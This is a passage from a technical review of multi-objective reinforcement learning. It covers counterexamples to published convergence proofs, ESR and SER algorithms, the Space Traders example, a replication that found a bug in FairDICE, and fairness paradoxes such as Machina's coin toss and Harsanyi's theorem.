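With two groups and the minimum as the scalarization function, RAVI scored 3.0, lower than the 4.1 for switching. But when RAVI maximized a generalized mean with p = −10, it scored 5.28, which corresponds to five deliveries to one group and six to the other. The exact recursion would therefore have found a policy with a minimum of at least 5, so an error in either the rounding or the implementation must have caused the lower score.

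### A convergence proof that fails

Fan and colleagues also state that the values in Welfare Q-Learning's table always converge. In their proof, they claim that the expected update is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two tables shrinks the largest gap between their entries to at most γ times its former size. Ordinary Q-learning's expected update has this property.

Two nearly tied actions are enough to stop the update from being a contraction. Suppose one table values the actions in some state at (10, 1) and (1, 10.1), and another values them at (10.2, 1) and (1, 10.1), so the largest gap between the tables is 0.2. If actions are ranked by the product of their two values, the second action is best in the first table, by 10.1 to 10, and the first action is best in the second table, by 10.2 to 10.1. The update for a preceding state therefore uses (1, 10.1) in one table and (10.2,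 1) in the other. With γ = 0.9, the gap at that preceding state becomes 0.9 × 9.2 = 8.28, but under a contraction it would be at most 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

The proof in the paper's supplement goes wrong at this point. It uses the action with the highest value on a single objective, but the algorithm selects the action with the highest welfare. These are the same action when there is only one reward.

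An update can converge without being a contraction, so this alone does not refute the theorem. A small loop does. Let γ = 0.5, and suppose the agent can stop and receive (4, 1), or wait, receive (0, 2) and return to the same state. The score is again the product:

- If the update assumes the agent will stop next time, waiting is worth (0, 2) + 0.5 × (4, 1) = (2, 2.5). Its product is 5, which beats 4 for stopping.
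- If the update assumes the agent will wait again, waiting becomes worth (0, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 2.5) = (1, 3.25). Its product is 3.25, so stopping is better.

The next update returns the values to (2, 2.5), and they alternate forever. No table of values is consistent with the choices it leads to, since waiting forever would be worth (0, 4), with a product of 0. A small learning rate would probably damp the oscillation and leave the estimate near (1.33, 3), where the two actions tie. The theorem is false as stated, although the experiments suggest that the algorithm can often find useful policies.

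### Newer algorithms for ESR

Later methods use neural networks, so they don't need a table entry for every accumulated vector. Two of them are the usual baselines. Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), from 2018, gives the policy network the accumulated reward as an input and credits every action in a run with the run's final score. Multi-Objective Categorical Actor-Critic (MOCAC), from 2023, adds a second network that predicts the probabilities of future return vectors, because averages are not enough to evaluate a policy under ESR.

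Peng, Pauwels and Baier simplify this with MOUAC, whose second network predicts only the expected final score from the state and accumulated reward. This is valid because adding the accumulated reward to the state makes the problem an ordinary MDP.

One test is Fishwood, where the agent spends each step fishing or gathering wood and needs two pieces of wood to cook each fish. MOUAC averaged 1.4 meals in 13 steps, compared with about 1.3 for MOCAC. The original MOCAC paper also reported 1.4 for MOCAC, so the evidence for an improvement on this task is weak.

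Their other environment gives an example of a policy with memory. An agent moves along a ladder of 60 rungs, earning reward for one objective on the top rail and for the other on the bottom rail. If the total rewards are x and y, the score is the smaller of 2x and y. Crossing between the rails takes half a point off each objective, and a quarter of moves go wrong. A simple rule is to stay on the current rail until its term in the score, 2x or y, leads the other by a set threshold. In simulations, the best threshold was about 13, with an expected score of about 20, though thresholds from 8 to 15 did nearly as well. If moves never went wrong, a score of about 40 would be possible.

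*Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) presents MO-CDQN, a Q-learning algorithm. Like MOCAC, it predicts a distribution over future return vectors. To choose an action, it adds the reward accumulated so far to each possible future vector, applies the scalarization function to each sum and averages the scores.

They also train several agents together, one for each scalarization function, and let them all learn from the same experience. The table gives some of the median scores over five training runs. DPMORL is an earlier method that trains a separate agent for each function.

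| Task and scalarization function | MO-CDQN | MO-CDQN with shared experience | DPMORL | EUPG | MOCAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit Tree, maximum | 8.55 | 8.52 | 8.94 | 8.06 | 8.05 |
| Fruit Tree, minimum | 4.11 | 4.81 | 2.99 | 3.07 | 2.04 |
| Fruit Tree, product | 24.8 | 36.0 | 24.8 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| Four-Room, product | 10.1 | 24.6 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Every method had the same total budget of 500,000 steps for five functions, but with shared experience each agent could learn from all 500,000 steps instead of only 100,000. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.5 for the 24.6 in Four-Room. The gap to the older methods there is still large.

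The theory behind MO-CDQN has a problem similar to the one in Welfare Q-Learning. Chouaki and colleagues state that if two predicted distributions have similar expected scores, an update will bring their scores even closer, provided the scalarization function is smooth enough. The minimum satisfies this condition, and under it a certain future of (0, 10) and a certain future of (0, 0) both score 0. After adding an immediate reward of (10, 0), with γ = 0.9, the totals are (10, 9) and (10, 0), which score 9 and 0. The difference has grown from 0 to 9, so the claim is false. It fails for the same reason as the ordinary Bellman equation, because a future's score does not determine what it will score once the agent adds past rewards.

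MO-CDQN's good results are not very surprising, because some of the tasks hardly test memory. In Fruit Tree, the agent receives its whole reward at the end, and in the standard version of Four-Room, the state lists the items the agent has collected. Fishwood is a better test because its state records only the agent's location. There, MO-CDQN reached a good policy in fewer than 100,000 steps, while MOCAC took more than 200,000 to reach similar scores.

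The distributions also need much more memory as objectives are added, because MO-CDQN divides each objective's range into levels and keeps a probability for every combination of levels. With 11 levels per objective, three objectives require 1,331 probabilities for each action, and six require about 1.8 million.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds memory after training. A separate network, QFair, takes the accumulated reward as an input and adjusts the action probabilities of an existing policy without changing the policy itself. The welfare function sorts the objectives from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight.

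Siddique and colleagues choose SER and argue that ESR cannot guarantee fairness. Fan and colleagues take the opposite view, and the choice again depends on whether the same users take part in many runs. The argument for giving QFair a memory is that the best action depends on the rewards so far, but this argument applies to ESR, not SER. Under SER, a randomized policy based only on the current state and the time left can achieve any average return that a policy with memory can.

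### Is one scalar reward enough?

The enlarged state is also relevant to a wider dispute about scalar rewards. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximizing a scalar reward is enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. They said such a reward could represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They regarded multi-objective learning as a set of special cases, and expected a solution to the general problem to cover them.

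Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a scalar reward is a special case of a vector reward, with only one component. They agree that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation. But they object that weighted sums miss outcomes in concave regions, and that no scalar value can represent some preferences, such as a lexicographic rule that uses the second objective only to break ties on the first. They also consider scalar rewards undesirable for a general artificial intelligence, even if sufficient, because of the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

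A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that no such reward can rank all policies exactly as a multi-objective rule does unless the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives. This result assumes that the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same.

The visitation frequencies from the earlier section suggest why. Any single reward's expected return is linear in those frequencies, and so is the average return on each objective. If the rule depends only on average returns, it must rank policies with the same averages equally, so the single reward must give them the same expected return. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of the average returns, plus a constant.

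For example, suppose the agent chooses once between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the rule maximizes the smaller of the two users' average rewards. Choosing each action with probability 0.5 scores 0.5, while always choosing the same action scores 0. Under any single reward, the value of the mix is the average of the two actions' values, so it can never be higher than both.

The result depends on requiring the reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate point out that for any deterministic stationary policy, there is a Markovian reward that makes it optimal. A designer could reward the actions that the policy takes, but would have to know the right policy already. Skalse and Abate also argue that the ranking of imperfect policies matters because agents rarely find the best policy in a complex environment.

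The result also depends on keeping the state fixed. In a second theorem, Skalse and Abate show that if two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable runs the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return must be a rescaled and shifted version of the other. So, for instance, no Markovian reward can produce the logarithm of the original return. But they note an exception when they count only the runs possible in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines the accumulated reward, and a reward at the end of the path can implement any function of the return.

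They give this exception little weight because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward might not work in another one. Adding accumulated reward and time to the state achieves the same effect with much less knowledge. The agent only has to add up the rewards it receives, and in every environment the scalar reward is u of the total, given at the end. For ESR, a scalar reward can therefore express any scalarization function, including the concave ones that weighted sums cannot reproduce.

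Enlarging the state in the same way does not solve the problem under SER, where a coin toss between two policies can still score higher than either policy, whatever the state records about the current run. A designer could carry reward totals over from one run to the next, but that would amount to using ESR on one long run.

The claim by Silver and his co-authors therefore holds for more multi-objective problems than their reference to weighted combinations suggests, provided the state includes what the agent has collected. Even the lexicographic example is less decisive than it looks, because the scalar 100x + y ranks individual runs correctly if both returns are whole numbers from 0 to 99. No scalar can represent the rule when the values can vary continuously, as average returns can.

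A similar reply applies to one of the biological arguments. Vamplew and colleagues say that pain and hunger cannot share one reward signal because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait. But a scalar reward that depended on the animal's current hunger could make food more urgent as time passed. Such a signal is possible, though that doesn't mean animals have one.

The argument about changing preferences is harder to answer. An agent that records the reward vectors can reuse its experience when preferences change, as the agents with shared experience did in Four-Room. The final scalar alone isn't enough to work out how past runs would have scored under a different function. Computing the scalar also requires tracking the separate totals, so even a designer who trains on a single reward still has to measure each objective.

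## Space Traders: why state-by-state choices miss the best average outcome

An agent that tracks its accumulated reward can again choose one action at a time under ESR, but this method fails under SER when chance affects which states the agent reaches. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* uses Space Traders, a two-step problem designed by Vamplew's group, to show why.

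A trader starts on planet A, takes a shipment to planet B and returns with the payment. Each leg has three routes, and a failure on either leg ends the run. A completed round trip earns 1 on the first objective, and the second objective is the negative of the time taken.

| Route | Chance of success | Time from A to B | Time from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 6, or 1 if pirates stop the ship | 8, or 7 if pirates stop the ship |
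| Teleporter | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The trader wants the shortest average time among policies that complete at least 88% of trips. There are nine deterministic policies, with these completion rates and average times:

| Outbound route | Indirect return | Direct return | Teleporter return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 22 | 90%, 19.9 | 85%, 12 |
| Direct | 90%, 14.5 | 81%, 12.6 | 76.5%, 5.5 |
| Teleporter | 85%, 8.5 | 76.5%, 6.7 | 72.3%, 0 |

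Three policies meet the threshold, and the fastest takes the direct route out and the indirect route back. The risk of the direct route is more worthwhile on the way out, where success saves 6 units of time, than on the way back, where it saves only 2.

Now suppose the agent applies the trader's rule in each state, working backwards as Q-learning does:

1. At B, the teleporter misses the 88% threshold. The other two routes meet it, and the direct one is faster on average (7.9 against 10), so the agent picks the direct route.
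2. At A, the agent expects to return directly. Its options are therefore 90% in 19.9, 81% in 12.6 and 76.5% in 6.7. Only the first meets the threshold, so the agent goes out indirectly.

The resulting policy completes 90% of trips in 19.9 units. The intended policy completes the same share in 14.5 units, so it Pareto-dominates the agent's choice.

### What the agent cannot see from planet B

The threshold applies to the whole trip, so if the trader reaches B with probability q, the return leg must succeed with probability at least 0.88/q. After an indirect outbound leg, the required probability is 88%, and the direct return is good enough. After a direct outbound leg, it is 97.8%, which only the indirect return can meet. After the teleporter, it is 103.5%, which is impossible.

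An agent that reaches B has accumulated zero reward on the first objective, whichever route it took. The time it has used would identify the route, but the local rule does not account for trips that failed before reaching B.

Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati analysed the same difficulty in a 2007 report on planning. In their example, the agent ends up on branch 1 with probability 0.2 and on branch 2 with probability 0.8, and it wants the lowest average cost with at least a 60% chance of success. On branch 1, one plan costs 50 and always succeeds, while another costs 10 and succeeds half the time. On branch 2, the only plan that can succeed costs 30 and works 75% of the time.

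The cheap plan on branch 1 succeeds only 50% of the time, which is below the 60% target. But the success rate over both branches is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 70%, and the cheap plan lowers the average cost by 8, so the agent should use it. If the plan on branch 2 worked only 60% of the time, the overall rate would fall to 58% and the agent would need the safe plan on branch 1. Branch 1 is the same in both cases, so no score computed from branch 1 alone can rank its plans correctly in both.

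Switching to ESR would remove this dependence but change the goal. The threshold would then apply to every trip, so only the policy that never fails, which takes 22 units of time, would qualify.

### Attempts to repair Q-learning

Ding's 2022 honours thesis, *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, tested several fixes. Ding, Vamplew and two colleagues later published revised experiments as *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*. They trained each method 20 times, for 20,000 trips each, and counted how often it ended with the intended policy. They repeated the tests with a learning rate that fell gradually to zero, which stops recent chance outcomes from moving the estimates late in training.

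| Method | Fixed learning rate | Learning rate falling to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Standard multi-objective Q-learning | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Redesigned reward | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Statistics from all trips (MOSS) | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| One choice among complete policies | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With the falling rate, the standard method chose the dominated policy in all 20 runs, as expected from the two-step reasoning. Its one success at the fixed rate was therefore probably due to noise.

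The redesigned reward subtracts 1 from the first objective when a trip fails on either leg. The scale now runs from −1 to 1, so the equivalent threshold is 0.76. An agent that took the direct route arrives at B with an expected total of −0.1. A direct return would add 0.8, giving 0.7, which is below the threshold. An indirect return would add 1, giving 0.9, so the agent now takes the safe, indirect route home. This works only because the total at B already includes the penalty for failing on the way there. When an extra state delayed the penalty, the total at B was zero again and the method found the intended policy in none of 20 runs.

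MOSS (multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning) addresses the cause more directly. It estimates how often trips reach the current state and what the other trips earn on average, then scores each action over all trips. For a trader who went out directly, a direct return scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and an indirect return scores 0.9, so MOSS correctly selects the indirect return.

But MOSS failed when the team swapped the travel times of the two legs, so that the best policy was to go out indirectly and return directly. MOSS still went out directly and returned indirectly in 15 runs at the fixed rate and in all 20 at the falling rate. Its statistics include exploratory trips, some of which fail before B, so the estimated chance of reaching B stays below 1 even if the agent's preferred policy always gets there. Once that estimate drops below 97.8%, the direct return seems too risky. Ding also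 tried a two-phase version that gathers statistics only from the preferred policy, but it didn't solve the problem. Since MOSS chooses the same policy whether or not it is the best one, its 20 out of 20 on the original problem is weak evidence that it works.

The last method treats each of the nine policies as a single action, and the agent commits to one before the trip starts. This removes state-by-state choice, so any remaining mistakes must come from noisy estimates. The method is useful mainly for diagnosis, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions per state, 20 states already give about 3.5 billion policies.

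### How much damage noise does

With the fixed learning rate of 0.01, an estimate of a 90% success rate has a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. The intended policy clears the threshold by only 2 points, so it will seem to fail about one time in six. Two faster policies with a true success rate of 85% will each seem to pass about one time in eight. With these error rates, the final choice should be correct in roughly 64% of runs, close to the 14 out of 20 that the team observed.

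In ordinary Q-learning, an agent misled by a small error picks an action that is nearly as good as the best one. Here a small error can move a policy across the threshold and lead the agent to a very different policy from the intended one. In one run, a lucky streak made the direct route on both legs look best for a while, although the agent completes only 81% of trips that way.

The thresholded rule is especially sensitive to such errors, and a smoother function would be less sensitive to noise. The experiments covered only tiny problems with exact tables, and a neural network would add its own errors. Neither a smoother function nor a neural network would remove the dependence on other branches.

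Another possible fix is to postpone the choice by keeping several value vectors at B, one for each return route, combining them with each outbound route, and picking from the nine totals at A. Vamplew's group point out that this would identify the intended policy, but the agent must remember which return route it assumed when choosing. The sets of vectors also vary in size from state to state, which makes them awkward for a neural network to learn.

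### A price for success

Methods that optimize the whole policy avoid this problem. The most direct one optimizes visitation frequencies, because average returns are linear in these frequencies and include every branch. If the scalarization function is concave, this is a convex optimization problem, so any local optimum is also global.

In Space Traders, the unknowns are the shares of trips that use each route on each leg. The outbound shares add up to 1, the return shares add up to the fraction of trips that reach B, and at least 0.88 of all trips must be completed. These conditions and the average time are all linear in the shares, so a linear program can find the minimum average time.

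The solution uses the teleporter for 80% of outbound legs and the indirect route for the other 20%, and always takes the indirect route back. It completes exactly 88% of trips and takes 0.2 × 12 + 0.88 × 10 = 11.2 units on average. If the trader accepts a random choice at A, this is better than the best deterministic policy, which averages 14.5 units.

The program also gives an exchange rate between success and time. At this solution, each extra percentage point of success takes 0.9 units of time, so a completed trip is worth 90 units. With this rate fixed, the agent can choose state by state again. At B, the indirect return is worth 90 − 10 = 80, the teleporter 76.5 and the direct route 73.1. Unlike the local threshold, the exchange rate depends on how the whole policy performs.

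At A, the teleporter and the indirect route are both worth 68, so the weight alone does not determine the 80–20 split between them. The direct route is worth 66.5, and no other weight makes the intended deterministic policy best, because that policy lies below the line between two others. A trader who does not randomize has to search the deterministic policies, which is not a convex problem.

### Learning the weights for the worst-off objective

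Solving the linear program requires a model of the environment. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) develops a learning method for one important case, maximizing the smallest of the objectives' average returns.

For any weights that add up to 1, a policy's smallest return is at most its weighted average, so the best achievable weighted average is an upper limit on the best achievable minimum. By linear programming duality, the lowest such limit over all weights equals the best achievable minimum. The agent can therefore search for the weights that minimize its best weighted average. Park and colleagues prove that this best weighted average is a convex function of the weights, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

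Even the right weights may not identify the right policy. In White's problem, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the search ends at equal weights and the correct value of 1.5 per step. But at those weights, always taking the first action scores the same as an even mix of the first two actions. An entropy bonus breaks the tie, as it did in CAPQL. With a bonus of size α, the agent takes each of the first two actions with probability 1/(2 + e^(−1/(2α))), which is 0.498 for α = 0.1.

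The learning algorithm alternates between improving the policy under the current weights and adjusting the weights to lower the best achievable score. The slope of that score with respect to each weight is the corresponding objective's average return, so the adjustment shifts weight towards the objective with the lowest average return. The algorithm estimates the slope by trying about 20 slightly different weightings and fitting a straight line to the scores.

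At a simulated junction with heavier traffic from the north and south, the rewards were the negative waiting times for the four directions. The worst direction scored −1,455 with the new method and −2,397 with equal weights. The method learned weights of 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. When Park and colleagues switched off the weight updates, the gap between the directions widened again, which is good evidence that the weights caused the improvement.

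The other main test is less informative about trade-offs because its objectives don't really conflict. It uses a version of Four-Room with one item of the first type and three of the second, so an agent that collects everything gets (1, 3), the only Pareto-optimal outcome. The method collected 0.96 and 2.88 on average, against 0.76 and 2.56 with equal weights. The second baseline in both tests, which scored −1,837 at the junction, was at a disadvantage because it maximizes the average of each run's minimum, an ESR goal, while the comparison used SER.

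### Weights from current averages

For smooth functions such as Nash welfare, a policy gradient method can calculate the weights instead of searching for them. It adjusts the parameters θ of a policy in the direction that most improves the score. Writing Jₘ for the average return on objective m, the chain rule gives:

∇u(J) = Σₘ (∂u/∂Jₘ) ∇Jₘ

The first factor in each term is the weight implicit in the welfare function, which for Nash welfare is 1 divided by the objective's average return. At every step, the agent estimates its average returns over many runs, computes the weights and slightly improves the weighted sum. The averages cover every branch the policy can enter, including those a particular run misses.

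However, the agent has only estimates of the averages. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that even an unbiased estimate of an average gives a biased estimate of a weight, because the average of 1/x is not 1 divided by the average of x.

In the even mix from the earlier two-step problem, each objective returns 9 or 1 with equal probability, and its correct weight is 0.2. If the agent estimates the average return from a single run, the weight is either 1/9 or 1, so the expected weight is 0.556. With ten runs it is 0.216, and with 100 it is 0.201. If both weights were inflated equally, the step would only be too long. But if one objective's returns are noisier than the other's, its weight is inflated more, and the agent favours that objective only because of the noise.

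Larger batches reduce the bias but use more data. If the weights change at a limited rate as the averages change, the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√B for a batch of B runs. Ganesh and Aggarwal show that existing policy gradient methods then need on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to come within ε of the best score. Halving the error takes about 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times in ordinary reinforcement learning.

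Their remedy gets the accuracy of a large batch while using few runs on average. The agent picks a batch size of 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, up to a maximum. It computes the weight from the whole batch and from half of it, multiplies the difference by the batch size, and adds the weight from a single run. The multiplication offsets the low probability of drawing a large batch, so on average the differences add up to the correction that the largest batch would make. With a maximum of 1,024 runs, the agent needs about ten runs per estimate on average. Combined with natural policy gradient, a standard method that rescales each step, this restores the 1/ε² rate.

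The remedy is unnecessary for Nash welfare. If the function is smooth enough, the bias shrinks as 1/B, which is consistent with the values 0.216 and 0.201, and the plain method already achieves the better rate. This holds only if every average return stays above some fixed positive value, because the weight 1/x grows without limit near zero. Neither guarantee covers the minimum, because its weights jump when a different objective becomes the lowest.

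Chebyshev scalarization has the same kind of jump. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, handle it by recomputing weights at each step to balance improving all objectives together with following the user's Chebyshev weights. Their method outperformed earlier ones on a large dataset of short-video recommendations. The theory guarantees only a Pareto-stationary policy, meaning that no small change in the parameters raises every objective at once, and such a policy may still be far from the Pareto front.

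### FairDICE and a multiplication error

*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends whole-policy optimization to offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. It maximizes a concave welfare function of the average returns, minus a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the visitation frequencies in the data. Like AETDICE, it learns one weight per objective along with the policy.

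In a small example, an agent chooses once between rewards of (1, 4) and (3, 1). Nash welfare is highest when it takes the first action 58% of the time. If the data contain that action 70% of the time and β is 1, the penalty raises this to 66%. As in AETDICE, the penalty also breaks the tie that the learned weights would otherwise leave.

To turn the result into a policy, FairDICE gives each action in the data an importance weight and trains the policy to imitate the actions in proportion to these weights. With equal weights, this would be plain behaviour cloning, which does not use reward.

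The first results looked strong. In a four-room maze with three goals, the agent learned from 300 runs of a random policy. Maximizing the sum of returns sent it mainly to the nearest goal. Maximizing Nash welfare made it visit all three almost equally and lowered the total return only from 0.086 to 0.082. On five simulated robots with two objectives each, FairDICE matched or beat the best Nash welfare that weighted-sum methods reached across 30 weightings. It also seemed to work about equally well for values of β from 0.0001 to 1.

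Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found that the robot results came from plain behaviour cloning, not the algorithm, because of a coding error. The code should have multiplied each action's importance weight by that action's log-probability and summed the products. Because the two lists had different shapes, it multiplied every weight by every log-probability instead. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and log-probabilities a and b, the intended sum is 1.5a + 0.5b, but the code computed 2a + 2b, so the importance weights had no effect.

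This explains the apparent robustness, since β acts only through the weights that the error removed. The original authors confirmed the mistake. It did not affect the maze experiment, and Adema and colleagues used the original code to reproduce its balanced visits to the three goals.

With the error corrected, performance on the robots depended heavily on β, and most values gave worse results than behaviour cloning. A value near 0.1 often worked, but no rule for choosing β held across datasets. After tuning, FairDICE clearly beat cloning on the expert data for the half-cheetah and roughly equalled it on most of the others. The need for tuning is a serious weakness because comparing values of β normally means running the policies, and offline learning is meant for situations where that is too risky or expensive.

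In the replication, behaviour cloning reached the Pareto front on many of the robot benchmark's datasets without any knowledge of the objectives. Adema and colleagues suggest that the policies that generated the data behaved similarly, so copying their average was already a good compromise. The supposedly amateur data were expert actions with random noise added, and cloning averages the noise away. High Nash welfare on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method has optimized Nash welfare.

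Their new tests were more favourable, but the results depended on the training data. One test modelled a government dividing benefits among 100 people in overlapping groups. Each person's benefit was a separate objective, so searching over weights would have been infeasible. The corrected FairDICE came close to a hand-written fair rule when trained on data from a random policy, but failed when the data came from a policy that always favoured one group. In the maze, the agent was less balanced when 80% of the visits in its data were to one goal than when visits were evenly split, though it was still fairer than an agent that maximized the total.

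## A coin toss for an indivisible prize: what a composite agent can coherently want

Optimizing the whole policy works in Space Traders only if the trader keeps to the plan. A trader who reconsidered at planet B would ignore the trips that had ended earlier and might choose differently. Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether an agent has good reason to keep to such a plan, and the answer affects whether SER is a coherent goal.

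The standard example comes from *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989). A mother has one indivisible treat and two children whom she likes equally well. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either outright, because the toss gives both a chance.

### The mother's preference has the form of SER

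Let (1, 0) mean that the first child gets the treat and (0, 1) that the second does. If the mother gives it to the first child with probability p, the average return is (p, 1 − p). The product of the two averages is p(1 − p), which is 0 if she gives the treat to either child with certainty and reaches its highest value, 1/4, with a fair coin. A mother who applies Nash welfare to average returns therefore prefers the coin toss, as in the example. So does one who maximizes the smaller of the two averages.

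ESR cannot produce this preference. It scores the same policy as:

p·u(1, 0) + (1 − p)·u(0, 1)

If u is symmetric between the children, u(1, 0) equals u(0, 1) and expected utility is the same for every p. Only one child gets the treat in any run, so a mother who follows ESR has no reason to toss a coin, however strongly u rewards balance. A weighted sum with equal weights is also the same for every p, and one with unequal weights is highest when the same child always gets the treat.

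The preference also conflicts with the independence axiom, which requires that preferring A to B implies preferring a gamble on A to the same gamble on B. Suppose the mother uses the product of the averages and compares two options:

- A gives the treat to the first child with probability 0.8 and otherwise to the second. The averages are (0.8, 0.2) and the score is 0.16.
- B gives it to the second child for certain. The averages are (0, 1) and the score is 0.

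She prefers A. Suppose a coin toss is added, so that on heads the first child gets the treat outright, and on tails the mother's chosen option applies. The gamble on A has averages of (0.9, 0.1) and scores 0.09, while the gamble on B has averages of (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.25. Her preference has reversed, although the coin toss added the same possible outcome to both options.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent satisfying independence and a few milder axioms ranks gambles by the average of some utility function over outcomes. An average never exceeds the largest number in it, so such an agent never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. The mother does prefer the toss to both results, so no utility function over who gets the treat can represent her preferences.

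*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) shows that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances are inconsistent with the independence axiom. It also points out that several well-known economic models of fair-minded behaviour don't capture this kind of fairness when economists extend them to gambles by averaging utility over outcomes, as ESR does.

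### Why she would toss again

Suppose the coin favours the first child. If the mother evaluates her options again from scratch, she faces the same choice as before. Handing over the treat scores 0 and another toss scores 1/4, so she tosses again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, and if she never stops, neither child gets anything. If the treat is an ice cream that loses a tenth of its size during each toss, less than half of it is left after seven tosses, whereas stopping after one would have given each child 0.45 of an ice cream on average.

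Under ESR, an agent could avoid mistakes like this by keeping track of its accumulated reward. That doesn't work here, because neither child has received anything before or after the toss. The only change is that the second child had a chance and lost, which is a fact about a branch that didn't happen.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, set out three conditions that an agent with such preferences cannot always meet together:

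- Reduction: the agent ranks plans in the same way as the one-off gambles they amount to.
- Consequentialism: the agent's choice at any moment depends only on what can still happen. (Moral philosophers use the word more broadly.)
- Dynamic consistency: the agent carries out the plan it chose at the start.

Reduction implies that the mother prefers the plan "toss once and give the treat to the winner" to giving the treat away outright. After the coin lands, Consequentialism implies that she prefers to toss again, so she abandons her plan and is dynamically inconsistent.

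How an agent responds to this depends on how far it looks ahead, as an example from Bradley and Stefánsson illustrates. It involves three people, here named Robin, Blake and Gale. A decision maker can give a prize to Robin outright or toss a coin between Blake and Gale, in which case the winner bears a small cost. Suppose the cost is a tenth of the prize, and the decision maker's score is the sum of the square roots of the three average returns. Giving the prize to Robin scores 1. The toss gives averages of (0, 0.45, 0.45) and scores 1.34, so it is better in advance. But once Blake has won, giving Blake the remaining 0.9 scores only 0.95, while giving the full prize to Robin still scores 1.

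A myopic agent, which does what looks best at each moment, tosses the coin and then gives Robin the prize whoever wins. A sophisticated agent foresees this and gives Robin the prize without a toss. It is consistent, but it can never have the fair toss it prefers. A resolute agent tosses the coin and gives the prize to the winner, even if Robin loses and would have got more out of it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

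An agent that ranks gambles by expected utility never gets into this position. For an agent made up of several parts, though, expected utility leaves few ways to combine what the parts want. The economist John Harsanyi proved this in 1955 for a group of people, under three assumptions:

1. Each member ranks gambles by expected utility. Write Uᵢ(L) for member i's expected utility from gamble L.
2. The group, or an impartial observer who chooses for it, also ranks gambles by expected utility, W(L).
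3. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. This is a form of the Pareto principle.

Everyone must also agree on the probabilities, an assumption that the next section drops. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant c:

W(L) = w₁U₁(L) + … + wₙUₙ(L) + c

If the group must also prefer one gamble to another whenever some member prefers it and nobody objects, the weights can all be positive.

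The proof has three steps. First, let U(L) be the vector of the members' expected utilities from L. By the third assumption, two gambles with the same vector are equally good for the group, so W(L) = f(U(L)) for some function f.

Second, consider a gamble that leads to L with probability λ and to M otherwise. Expected utility averages over probabilities, so each member's utility from this gamble is the weighted average of their utilities from L and M. The group's utility is the same weighted average of W(L) and W(M). Writing a for U(L) and b for U(M), we get:

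f(λa + (1 − λ)b) = λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b)

Third, this has to hold for every pair of achievable vectors and every λ, so f must be a weighted sum plus a constant. If f rises whenever one member gains and no other member loses, the weights can be positive.

The same proof works for an agent with several objectives if policies replace gambles and average returns replace the members' utilities. If the agent ranks policies by the expected utility of their runs, and is indifferent between any two policies with the same average return vector, it must be maximizing a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate use a similar argument for their result about scalar rewards.

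The theorem doesn't specify the weights or the units of each member's utility. The weights are meaningful only once the units are fixed, because doubling a member's utilities and halving that member's weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

Harsanyi's theorem also concerns utilities, which need not be proportional to goods. Suppose two people each get utility √x from x units of a good. Dividing ten units equally then gives a total utility of 2√5, or about 4.5, while giving everything to one person yields about 3.2. A group that follows Harsanyi can therefore favour equal shares of goods if each additional unit benefits a person less than the one before. ESR with the logarithmic form of Nash welfare is an example, because it sums the users' expected log returns. It satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions if the users rank gambles by the expected logarithm of what they receive.

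None of this helps with the mother's treat. However much utility a child would gain from the treat, a half chance of getting it is worth half as much. With equal weights, the coin toss gives the same total utility as giving the treat to either child outright.

### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case of this form against Harsanyi. Two people have equal claims to something indivisible, and tossing a fair coin to decide who gets it seems better than choosing one of them. Harsanyi's theorem implies that giving it to the first person, giving it to the second, and tossing the coin are equally good. This table, adapted from one by Bradley and Stefánsson, shows each option's outcome for each way the coin could land, and each person's chance before the toss.

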